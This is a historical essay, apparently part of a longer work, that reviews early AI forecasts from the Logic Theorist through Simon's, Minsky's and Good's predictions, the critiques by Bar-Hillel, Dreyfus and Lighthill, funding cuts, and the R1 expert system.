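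They gave the program the first 52 theorems of the second chapter of *Principia*, in order. Once it had proved a theorem, it could use that theorem in later proofs. It proved 38, about half of them in less than a minute each. History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* adds that the program found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85.

The program was a good reason for excitement, because Peirce had doubted that a machine could find its way through a proof, and this one did so by methods resembling a student's. Newell and colleagues went further and wrote that "nothing more need be added to the constitution of a successful problem solver". But they had tested the program only on short proofs in one elementary branch of logic.

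Newell and colleagues' timings show how much harder longer proofs were for the program. With all the earlier theorems available, it proved theorem 2.12 in one step, which took about ten seconds. When they gave it only the axioms and one helpful theorem, the proof needed three steps and took fifteen minutes. That is 90 times as long for two more steps, or about 9.5 times as long for each. At this rate, a ten-step proof would take about 200 years. A computer a million times faster would get from three steps to only nine in the same fifteen minutes. Peirce's example of a hard proof had 70 or 80 steps. These estimates rest on only two timings, but Newell and colleagues reported the same pattern across the 52 theorems, with the time rising "perhaps exponentially" with each step.

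Giving the program more theorems did not always help. It took 45 minutes to prove theorem 2.48 when it had all the earlier theorems, because so many of them led to dead ends. It took about 15 minutes when it had only the axioms and one useful theorem that someone had chosen for it.

The logician Hao Wang thought the heuristics were unnecessary. In the summer of 1958 he wrote a program for an IBM 704 computer that proved all 52 theorems in less than five minutes, most of it spent on reading and printing. *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (Wang, 1960) describes the method, which in effect looks for a case that makes the theorem false. For example, "not (P or Q) implies not-P" could be false only if P were true and "P or Q" were false. But "P or Q" is false only when P is false, so P would have to be both true and false. That is impossible, so the theorem holds. Each step removes a word such as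 "or" or "not", so the search always ends. Wang's program took about three seconds to prove this theorem, compared with twelve minutes for the Logic Theorist.

Newell and colleagues justified their heuristics by comparing them with an algorithm that would have taken hundreds or thousands of years. Wang thought they had chosen a particularly bad algorithm, and wrote that they "failed even to kill the chicken with their butcher's knife". Davis (2001), in *The Early History of Automated Deduction*, thinks that Wang missed the purpose of Newell and colleagues, which was to understand how people think, but that their comparison invited the criticism.

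Wang's method could not avoid the explosion for long either. It always gives an answer in the simplest part of logic, but no method always gives one in logic that can express most of mathematics. Davis recounts that the first general programs for this richer logic could prove only the simplest theorems. In 1965 Alan Robinson introduced a much better method, resolution, but it too could easily produce many thousands of statements without reaching a proof.

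### Four predictions for 1967

On November 14, 1957, Simon gave an after-dinner speech in Pittsburgh to the Operations Research Society of America, whose members used mathematics to improve how businesses and armies were run. He had written the speech with Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints long passages from it. Simon said that most important decisions in business were too vague for existing mathematical methods, but that researchers now had the beginnings of a theory of how people handle such problems. He warned that successful programs were "still very few". He then made four predictions for the next ten years.

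The first prediction was that a computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". A chess expert quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* laughed after reading about the program behind this prediction. In 1968 the strongest programs were still well below master level, according to *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, a page on Boys Who Cried AI, an online record of failed forecasts. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, almost thirty years after the predicted date.

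The founders were wrong about what the chess milestone would mean, as well as when it would come. Muehlhauser quotes a history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who recall that the early researchers expected the essence of great chess to reveal "the core of human intellectual behavior". Deep Blue did not reveal this, because it could only play chess.

Simon and Newell's second prediction was that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". None had by the deadline of 1967. The Logic Theorist had found a new proof of theorem 2.85, but the theorem was already known. A good early candidate is the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra from the 1930s that a program called EQP solved in 1996. Specialists cared about it, though few other mathematicians did. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Scott Aaronson reported in October 2026 that AI had proved,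 is undoubtedly important. A strict reader could still object that the computers didn't discover either theorem, since people had already conjectured both. If a proof is enough, the prediction came true 29 years late with the Robbins conjecture or 59 years late with the Unique Games Conjecture.

Wang, who had harshly criticized the Logic Theorist, shared some of this hope. He expected his approach to lead to machine proofs of difficult new theorems "in the not too remote future". According to The Harvard Crimson's *Mathematician Cites Limits of Computers*, he said in 1960 that the results so far were slight but better than he had expected.

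The third prediction was that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having "considerable aesthetic value". Simon's evidence was the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois, which had already composed some counterpoint in the style of the Renaissance composer Palestrina. He reported that "a competent judge" found it aesthetically interesting. By 1967 computer music had interested some composers, but critics had not accepted it in the way Simon meant. It is hard to say when the prediction came true, because it does not specify how many critics must agree, but the late 1990s seem reasonable. By then the composer David Cope had a program that imitated famous composers, and in 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook one of its pieces for real Bach. However, the judges were an audience rather than a panel of critics, and Cope had selected the music from which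 the program worked.

The fourth prediction was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about programs. Newell and colleagues had argued that a program could be a theory, just as a set of equations can. If a psychologist believes that people solve a puzzle by certain steps, then the problems that are hard for people should also be hard for a program that takes those steps, which anyone can check. Their next program, the General Problem Solver, compared its current situation with its goal and looked for an action that would reduce the difference. This Could Be Important's *Allen Newell* describes the book that followed in 1972, *Human Problem Solving*, as highly influential in cognitive psychology, the study of processes such as memory and reasoning.

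But most theories in psychology had not become programs by 1967, and they still have not. Newell himself spent decades trying to overcome the limits of these early programs as a general theory of the mind, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024). His last book, *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), proposed one such theory, embodied in the program Soar. *The Research of Allen Newell* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) traces his path from the Logic Theorist to Soar. Cognitive psychologists now routinely describe the mind as processing information, and a defender could say this comes close to a "qualitative statement" about programs. The prediction would then be true of one branch of psychology from about the 1970s, but not of most theories.

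All four predictions rested on the same few programs and on the belief that progress would continue at the same speed, so their failure in 1967 was in effect one mistake. If Simon and Newell had allowed forty years instead of ten, they would have been right about chess and perhaps about music.

Simon also said that there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and that "in a visible future" they would handle every kind of problem that people had applied their minds to. He gave no date for this prediction of human-level AI, but the ten-year predictions he made alongside it suggest that he did not expect a long wait.

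### "Any work that a man can do"

In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Machines could not do this by 1980. Muehlhauser argues, however, that people who quote the sentence exaggerate its claim, because Simon went on to discuss which jobs people would keep.

Simon's answer depended on the economic principle of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can do as much bookkeeping as ten people, but only as much plumbing as two. It is better at both, but a firm with only a few such machines gains most by using them for bookkeeping and employing people as plumbers. Simon expected people to keep an advantage in work that required handling rough surroundings flexibly, such as operating earth-moving equipment. He also expected them to keep some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services.

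Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have been predicting anything like high-level machine intelligence. This is right if the term means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, since Simon thought people would remain the cheaper choice for many jobs. But people can have a comparative advantage in jobs that machines are also able to do. Simon wrote "technologically" before the famous sentence and "economically" before the list of human jobs. Read literally, the sentence predicts machines with the full range of human abilities by 1980, and the context qualifies only what that would mean for employment.

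Minsky was more cautious at first. In 1961, aged 33, he wrote that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and added that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. Minsky died in 2016, before any machine had done so, but the word "may" makes the statement almost impossible to refute.

In the same year, Minsky said in a panel discussion that an IBM 704 with more memory might be as intelligent as a person "in fairly broad areas", although he doubted it. He also offered to bet that a well-programmed 704 could read printed letters faster than a human. John Pierce, an executive director of research at Bell Laboratories, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 smartphone was 2.9 million times faster than the 704.

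In 1967, Minsky predicted that "within a generation" few "compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, its deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. By then machines could play excellent chess, but they could not hold an ordinary conversation or understand a children's story, so the forecast failed, even when read in context.

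### The quotation in *Life*

On November 20, 1970, *Life* magazine published "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person", an article by Brad Darrach about a robot in California. It quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell jokes and fight. It would then educate itself to genius level within months. Darrach wrote that other researchers thought Minsky's dates somewhat hopeful, and that many said "give us 15 years".

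Minsky denied having said this, though people still quote it as the typical forecast of its time. Muehlhauser collects the evidence. Two histories of AI report that Minsky protested as soon as the article appeared, and one says he wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that Darrach described seeing it hurry down halls, but that the team had shown him nothing because they were changing computers.

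The article also misspells the robot's name, Shakey, as "Shaky" and calls Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". Darrach wrote that the robot could explore the moon for months without instructions, but it could barely get down a straight corridor.

All this makes the quotation too unreliable to count as a forecast by Minsky, but it doesn't show that he was cautious in 1970. In the 1997 interview, he recalled sharing McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years" of hard work. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky giving that estimate is from 1981, and the earliest for McCarthy is from 1977, when he said "five to 500 years". What Minsky wrote in 1967 was much more optimistic, so he may well have remembered his later opinion as his earlier one.

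### Good's intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, made several dated forecasts and explained his reasoning more fully than was usual. In 1959 he wrote that once people had built a good enough machine, they could have it design a better one. At that point an "explosion" would "clearly occur", and people could hand all the problems of science to machines.

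Good defended the first part of this in 1962 with an argument from evolution. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. He inferred that most of the difficulty lay in building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more than the lizard, but a "baby Newton" would cost only slightly more than an ordinary baby. People could educate the baby Newton, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor.

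The argument assumes that what took evolution longest will also be hardest for engineers, and that the later abilities will follow easily. In practice, engineers achieved some of the later abilities first. Simon had reported in 1957 that a computer already played "a pretty fair game" of draughts (checkers), long before any robot could move around as well as Good's lizard.

In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition makes an intelligence explosion easier to argue for. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any human, and the machine it designed should be better still.

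This shows that such a machine could improve on human designs, but not that the improvements would be explosive. That depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. Ability grows without limit if each machine is better than the last by the same percentage and takes no longer to develop. But if each gain is half as large as the one before, the total never reaches twice the first gain. Factories and experiments might also delay a new machine, however quickly its designer could think. Good wrote "clearly" without addressing these questions, which are still the main points of disagreement about the idea.

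His dates changed over eleven years:

| Written | What Good expected | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" | about 1979 (between 1972 and 1989) |
| 1962 | A machine that starts the explosion | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | more likely than not before the end of the century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994, give or take ten years |

The first forecast was conditional. Good thought the brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if it was built within the next hundred years, which he rated only as more likely than not. If he gave that a 60% chance, and 1979 was his median assuming it happened, then he gave the brain only a 30% chance of being built by 1979, and his overall median was much later.

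The dates in the table get later partly because the forecasts are about different things, since a useful artificial brain need not surpass every human. The forecasts of 1965 and 1970 agree, but between 1962 and 1970 the expected date did become sixteen years later. Good was at least willing to revise his forecasts and give a margin of error, but 2004, the latest date in his widest range, passed without an ultraintelligent machine.

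### How common the optimism was

Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and looked up many of the original forecasts. He concluded that enthusiasm for human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate what the best-known forecasts claimed. Both conclusions seem right.

Simon, Minsky and Good all expressed their enthusiasm in writing, and McCarthy probably shared it. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build "a fully intelligent machine in a decade", and in 2006 McCarthy said AI had turned out to be harder than the founders thought. According to a history by Harvey Newquist, most early researchers also underestimated the problem of learning how people think, which they regarded as minor and expected to take only a few years.

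The optimistic forecasts came from a few prominent people, and most early papers on AI did not mention dates. Researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it, so the published forecasts probably make the field look more optimistic than it was. Even at Dartmouth, the engineer Julian Bigelow was less hopeful about what thinking machines could do in a few years, according to Solomonoff's notes. In 1963 Shannon expected "remarkable advances" from heuristic programs within ten or twenty years, but he thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. In a 1972 survey by the British researcher Donald Michie, only 27% of the computer scientists who answered expected machines to reach adult human level within twenty years.

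Muehlhauser guesses that if he had spent less than 15 hours on the question in those years, mostly talking to optimists, he might well have believed them. If he had spent more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published an attack on the field's methods. He admits this is hard to know with hindsight.

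The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider gave a more careful estimate in his 1960 paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis". He was interested in partnerships in which people would set goals and judge results while computers did the routine work. Whether these were worth developing depended on how soon computers could manage alone. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines could not do much thinking or problem solving of military importance by themselves until 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

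Licklider gave 1980 as the earliest date at which machines might work alone, and as a lower bound it held up. His proposal did not depend on the date, because if human-level AI came late, people would have longer to use the partnership. They did, and for decades most of what computers contributed to intellectual work came from people using them in roughly the way he had described.

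## Critics, doubters and the first cuts in funding, 1960–1975

While Simon, Minsky and Good were naming early dates, others predicted that the work would stall, or that machines would never do certain things. "Programs translate badly", "they will not translate well soon" and "no machine ever will" are different claims, and the last can be false even if the first two are true. The critics often moved from one kind of claim to the next without warning, so their claims need to be scored separately.

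### "The box was in the pen"

Machine translation was among the first parts of AI to lose funding, after attracting large sums early. In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program in New York that translated Russian sentences into English. It had only 250 words and six rules of grammar, but according to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, it led people to expect high-quality automatic translation in the near future.

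The Israeli philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had worked on machine translation himself. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) gave the example of a boy named John who looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." Any reader of English knows at once that "pen" here means a playpen and not a writing tool, but Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work this out.

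The mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research on machine translation, thought that enough of the surrounding words would always show what a word meant. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only for intelligent readers, who also know that a toy box fits into a playpen and not into a writing pen. No dictionary or grammar contains that fact. Relying on nearby words can even cause errors. A program that takes "pen" to mean the writing tool whenever "inkstand" is nearby will translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but "The inkstand was in the pen" incorrectly.

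Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He replied that this would take a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical" because the facts people know are in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

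Bar-Hillel also warned against what he called the "80% fallacy". A program might cut the possible readings of a Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty and seem nearly finished. He expected the last 20% of the work to take many times the effort of the first 80%, and thought a few percent could never be done. He recommended that machines produce rough translations for people to correct. Oettinger (1963), who had built an early mechanical dictionary at Harvard, broadly agreed with his critique.

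In 1966 ALPAC, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, found that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect" (quoted by Muehlhauser). Its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, had asked Minsky how long his bets would take to come true. By the time of the report, American agencies had spent well over $16 million on machine translation research. The government then stopped funding translation projects.

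Both verdicts were right about the next few decades, and Bar-Hillel had also explained why. But his broader denials were wrong. Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that fully automatic translation would "never approach" the quality of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts. Language models now come close to that quality in widely written languages, and they can also handle sentences like his pen example. That example is too famous to be a fair test, but in 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed similar puzzles, such as what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". By 2019 the best language models solved about 90% of them.

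Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs knowledge of the world, but nobody had to write an encyclopedia to supply it, because later models learned it from ordinary text. He came close to seeing this elsewhere in his 1960 survey, where he predicted, correctly so far, that machines unable to learn "in a sophisticated sense of this word" would never translate consistently well.

### Taube's argument from Gödel

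The librarian Mortimer Taube attacked the whole field in a 1961 book. His main argument relied on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed how to take formal rules of proof that are rich enough for arithmetic and construct a statement that amounts to "these rules do not prove this statement". If the rules proved it, they would prove something false. So if the rules are consistent, they do not prove it, and it is true.

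Taube concluded that a machine could not be intelligent because it follows formal rules. The same year, the philosopher John Lucas argued that a person can see the truth of Gödel's statement, which a machine bound by the rules cannot prove, and that a mind is therefore not a machine.

Muehlhauser replies that the human brain is intelligent without violating Gödel's theorem, so a machine could be too. Armstrong and colleagues identify a hidden assumption in Lucas's version, that a real computer program resembles a perfect logical system more than it resembles a person. People reason well enough despite making mistakes and holding contradictory beliefs, and a program can be fallible in the same way. Another gap in the argument is that the Gödel statement is true only if the rules are consistent, and a person who cannot check this has no advantage over the machine.

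The argument also implies very little about what machines will be able to do. Armstrong and colleagues looked for a testable forecast in Lucas, and the closest they could find was that advanced AI would have trouble with self-reference. Taube was easier to refute on another point. He seems to have argued that machines could not learn, although he admitted that some programs had already learned to play games such as checkers.

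### Dreyfus and the man in the tree

The most substantial critic was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Brey (2001) writes that RAND, where Newell had worked on the Logic Theorist, hired Dreyfus to evaluate its AI research through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there. According to exl.pages.dev's *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, Paul Armer had expected an impartial critic and delayed the resulting paper before deciding that an unwelcome conclusion was no reason to suppress it.

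*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) began by comparing claims with results. A leading cyberneticist had praised a geometry program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had supposedly missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that Pappus had known the proof around AD 300. Herbert Gelernter, who created the program, had written in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but this did not happen. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. Even Bar-Hillel, who collected failed prophecies, had repeated in 1959 an estimate that a versatile machine for reading print was about five years away, and it had not appeared.

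Dreyfus saw the same pattern in every branch of the field, with early success on simple tasks followed by unexpected difficulty. Researchers nevertheless described each success as progress towards human intelligence. By that standard, he wrote, a man who had climbed a tree could report that he was on his way to the moon. The mistake, later known as the first-step fallacy, is to assume from an early success that the same method can reach the final goal.

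He then tried to explain why the methods would run out. He thought people relied on three ways of handling information that programs lacked.

The first was "fringe consciousness". In a record of a chess player thinking aloud, the player notices that an opposing rook is undefended and then works through possible moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon had themselves estimated that people consider fewer than 100 positions before a move, so Dreyfus thought the player could not have found the rook by checking the pieces one by one. He argued that a vague awareness of the whole board had drawn the player's attention to one part of it. He called this "zeroing in", and he called the step-by-step analysis that followed "counting out", which was the only one of the two that programs could do.

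People can also tell what is essential in a problem from what is accidental. Newell and Simon had compared their General Problem Solver with a student working on the same logic exercise. The student realized that a new step would undo an earlier one, and went back to correct the earlier step. Nothing in the program corresponded to this. When the researchers later added planning, they first sorted the program's twelve operations into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus objected that they had done the part requiring insight themselves, before the programming began.

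Finally, people tolerate ambiguity. "Stand near me" means one distance to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, and neither listener needs an exact figure. Dreyfus thought a program would need one. He also thought it could fix the meaning of one word only after fixing the meanings of all the others, so the process would be circular. He believed that recognizing a face or an unfamiliar Cézanne required all three abilities together.

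From this he drew a map of what digital computers could do:

| Kind of activity | Examples | Prospects for digital computers, according to Dreyfus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple association | Word-by-word translation, mazes by trial and error | Good |
| Simple formal | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, reading a typed page | Good |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go, proofs where no general method exists | Small |
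| Non-formal | Riddles, translating ordinary language, recognizing distorted patterns | None |

Digital computers now do everything in the last two rows.

### The reply from MIT

Newell and Simon criticized the paper vigorously, but Muehlhauser found that few researchers in the field responded, and that those who did often misrepresented what Dreyfus had written. The longest response came from Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, who accused Dreyfus in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) of knowing nothing about the technical issues.

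Papert's best point was his reply to Dreyfus's horse-racing example. Dreyfus had argued that a bettor may need to know almost anything, such as whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod or whether the jockey has just fought with the owner. A machine that considered every such fact would never finish, he argued, and one that left some out would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert replied that every person leaves facts out too, and sometimes does worse than another person. Dreyfus's argument shows that a machine cannot be infallible, but a machine does not need to be infallible to be as intelligent as a human.

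Papert also pointed out that Dreyfus never considered quantities. A task that was too much for the computers of 1965 might be manageable for a computer with a million times the capacity. Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from what Papert called the "puny machines" of their first decade.

In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play chess against a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and the program won easily. The newsletter *SIGART* printed the game under a phrase from Dreyfus's paper, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the situation in 1965, not making a prediction. The sentence did refer to existing programs, but he had also written that the boundary of what computers could do "may be near". Greenblatt's program played respectable tournament chess, which was evidence that the boundary was not near in chess.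 Simon's forecast of a computer champion by 1967 still failed, as Dreyfus had expected.

### Right about the programs, wrong about the computers

Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's opponents until he read Dreyfus's paper. He now thinks its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong and colleagues agree, but point out that this would have been hard to recognize because Dreyfus was an outsider contradicting the people who had built the programs, and such outsiders are usually wrong. They quote the historian Daniel Crevier's view that researchers might have acted on some of Dreyfus's suggestions much earlier if he had been less aggressive.

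The main fault in Dreyfus's paper is its use of the term "digital computer". He accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics of a brain, though he thought this hopeless in practice. His arguments were therefore about programs that work through explicit facts and rules, yet he concluded that significant progress on his two harder kinds of activity "must await computers of an entirely different sort". Muehlhauser treats this as loose wording, common at the time. Armstrong and colleagues are stricter, and disregard Dreyfus's later statement that he never claimed AI's achievements were impossible. Their stricter reading seems fair, since the same standard counts Simon's "any work that a man can do" as a failed forecast. In a later essay, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus did distinguish research that used computers to manipulate symbols from research that used them to simulate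 neurons.

Dreyfus thought only Claude Shannon had understood the difficulty. In 1961, while explaining why nobody could yet imitate a brain, Shannon said that recognizing patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer. He expected that it would work with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", and that none of its components would have a simple job that anyone could describe. In 1963 he added that first-rate translation would need some notion of meaning. He thought simulated networks of nerve cells were promising in the long run, but expected nothing spectacular from them for a decade or two, because the brain had billions of cells and the simulations had at best a few thousand.

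Shannon's forecast was the best of the period. Neural networks did produce the breakthroughs, decades later, and it is usually impossible to say what a single number in a network is for. He was only half right about the hardware, because the networks run on digital chips, but these chips do thousands of calculations at once instead of one after another.

### The Lighthill report

The decisive critic in Britain was Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids. Edinburgh's AI researchers wanted an expensive American computer, and the Science Research Council, which paid for much of the country's university science, was receiving more and more applications in the field. Its chairman asked Lighthill for an independent opinion. Lighthill finished his survey in July 1972, and the council published it the next year, with comments by four other scientists, in *Lighthill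 Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He described the survey as a lay person's view after two months of reading and conversation.

Lighthill's report was less independent than it looked. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows from the archives that the council steered Lighthill before he began. Agar also traces Lighthill's criticisms to his career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems.

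Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, meaning machines for specific jobs such as reading printed characters. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B was the "bridge" between them, mainly building robots that imitate human abilities without doing any useful job. He thought A and C had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped. He also thought that treating AI as a single field required a convincing case for B, and he found none. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) notes that he approved of AI as a tool for other sciences but was far more dismissive of research into AI for its own sake.

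Lighthill's technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. In theorem proving, he wrote, it had disappointed hopes by "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". He argued that general methods therefore failed on problems of realistic size, and that programs worked only when people supplied detailed knowledge of the problem. This was a mostly fair description of the programs of 1972. The main exception was SHRDLU, a program by Terry Winograd that carried out English instructions about toy blocks. Lighthill praised it highly but warned against generalizing from one success.

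In his reply to Lighthill, the Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham basically agreed. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked on AI at Edinburgh, accepted that its main value was in explaining human thought, but wanted more attention to the mind's software and less to the brain's hardware. Donald Michie, who led Edinburgh's robot research, thought Lighthill was unqualified and too hasty. Agar finds this ironic, because Michie had divided the field in much the same way as Lighthill in the 1960s, into two main areas and a bridge between them.

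McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* observed that Lighthill listed many researchers but cited no specific papers. McCarthy's stronger objection was that Lighthill's categories left no place for what he himself considered the field's main business, the study of problem solving in general, independent of any application or of how brains do it. If AI is a subject of this kind, showing that category B is weak as a bridge does not show that the work in it is worthless.

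According to the encyclopedia entry *Lighthill report*, Lighthill also predicted that within 25 years A would become ordinary engineering, C would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon B. Much of A and C did develop as he predicted, but researchers did not abandon B. In August 1997, at the end of the 25 years, research groups from several countries brought robots to Japan for the first RoboCup, a soccer tournament. The combinatorial explosion was not a permanent barrier either, because programs later learned from examples which possibilities were worth examining.

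### What the cuts amounted to

Lighthill's report severely damaged confidence in AI among British academics and the council for almost a decade. One standard textbook, quoted by Muehlhauser, says the government ended support at all but two universities. Research continued on a smaller scale until a new national program began in the early 1980s. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh flourish, with Michie moved "to the sidelines".

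American funding also became harder to get. The Mansfield Amendment required the Defense Department's research agency to favor projects with a military purpose. Neural network research had lost funding even earlier. In 1969 Minsky and Papert published a book proving that simple networks could not do certain tasks, and according to the textbook, money for neural networks then dwindled to almost nothing. The proofs were sound, but they did not cover the larger, layered networks that later succeeded, so cutting this funding was probably the most damaging misjudgment of the period.

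Other histories describe a milder slump. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson recalled that the promise of useful applications kept overall funding up during the 1970s and dated the start of a boom to 1975.

### Michie's survey

Researchers themselves were more divided in these years than either the founders' promises or the attacks on them suggest. In 1972 Michie asked British and American computer scientists, most of them in or near the field, when machines would show intelligence at an adult human level. Muehlhauser reports the answers:

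| Time expected | Dates | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 years or less | By 1992 | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 1992 to 2022 | 32% |
| More than 50 years | After 2022 | 42% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Muehlhauser gives the number of respondents as 67, but no whole number out of 67 rounds to 32%. The three figures do fit 16, 19 and 25 people out of 60, so perhaps seven did not answer this question.

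The first two groups, nearly three in five respondents, were wrong. The largest group was right that it would take more than fifty years, but nobody asked respondents how confident they were, so the survey doesn't show whether the cautious ones had good reasons for their answer or just chose the safer one. Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on this question until 2005.

### Things machines would never do

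The critics were most accurate when they limited their claims to a particular method and period. Translation by dictionary and grammar stalled, chess programs missed their deadline, and general problem solvers failed on realistic problems. Claims that no machine, or no digital computer, could ever do a task fared worst. Armstrong and colleagues could already list several such failures in 2014. By then computers beat every human at chess, translated most passages at least understandably, and had won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, whose clues are full of wordplay. Papert reports that in 1967 Dreyfus doubted that a computer could move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. By 1988 Russell Andersson of Bell Laboratories had built a robot that played it.

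Any list of failed predictions that machines would never do something is one-sided, because there is no date by which such a prediction would count as correct. Most of these predictions failed because the critics assumed that no new method would come along. They were right that the best method of their day would not be enough.

The same thing happened with Go, which Dreyfus had grouped with chess in 1965. In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". He had good reason to think so, because Deep Blue's method would not have worked for Go. A Go player has roughly 250 legal moves to choose from, against about 30 in chess, and nobody could write down a reliable rule for judging who was ahead.

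In March 2016, less than 19 years later, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. It had learned from records of human games and then from playing against itself. One neural network took in the whole board and suggested a few promising moves, a second estimated who was winning, and a search worked through the possible continuations. In Dreyfus's terms, the program used digital computers first to zero in on promising moves and then to count out what might follow.

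## Expert systems and the Fifth Generation project, 1980–1992

Lighthill had noticed that AI programs worked only when people supplied detailed knowledge of the problem. During the 1970s researchers turned this weakness into a method by writing expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules taken from human specialists in one narrow field. By the early 1980s companies were paying for them, and Japan had begun a ten-year national project to build computers for related kinds of program. Most of the promises made in these years fell short of human-level AI, though people often describe the period as a second wave of belief that it was imminent.

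### How R1 configured a computer

The best-known expert system checked orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which sold its VAX computers as collections of parts. A typical order had about 90 components, and customers often left out something essential. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) reports that DEC had failed three times to automate order checking with ordinary programs. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began the fourth attempt in December 1978. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) explains that the program took a customer's order, added whatever was missing, and drew diagrams for the technician who would assemble the machine.

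R1 had 772 rules, each with some conditions and an action. One rule, slightly simplified, was to connect a disk drive to two controllers if the program was assigning devices, the drive had two ports and was still unassigned, and two controllers of the right type were free. The program kept a description of the partly configured machine in memory. At each step, it looked for rules whose conditions matched the description and carried out one of them, which changed the description. An average order took 1,056 steps and two and a half minutes of computing.

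Configuring an order could easily have led to a combinatorial explosion. On average, three different rules could follow any given rule, and a typical order needed about 800 steps, not counting those that produced diagrams. A program that chose blindly would face 3⁸⁰⁰ possible sequences, a number with 382 digits. R1 avoided almost all of this search because its rules' conditions were so specific that nearly every step they allowed led towards an acceptable machine. It had to try alternatives only when deciding the sequence of certain circuit boards, and it rarely made more than two unsuccessful attempts.

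In late 1979 six experts checked R1's work on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes in its knowledge. After the rules were corrected, it configured all the orders properly, though repeating the same orders was not a demanding test. Its later record is better evidence, since by 1986 it was configuring more than 97% of DEC's orders for one family of VAX computers.

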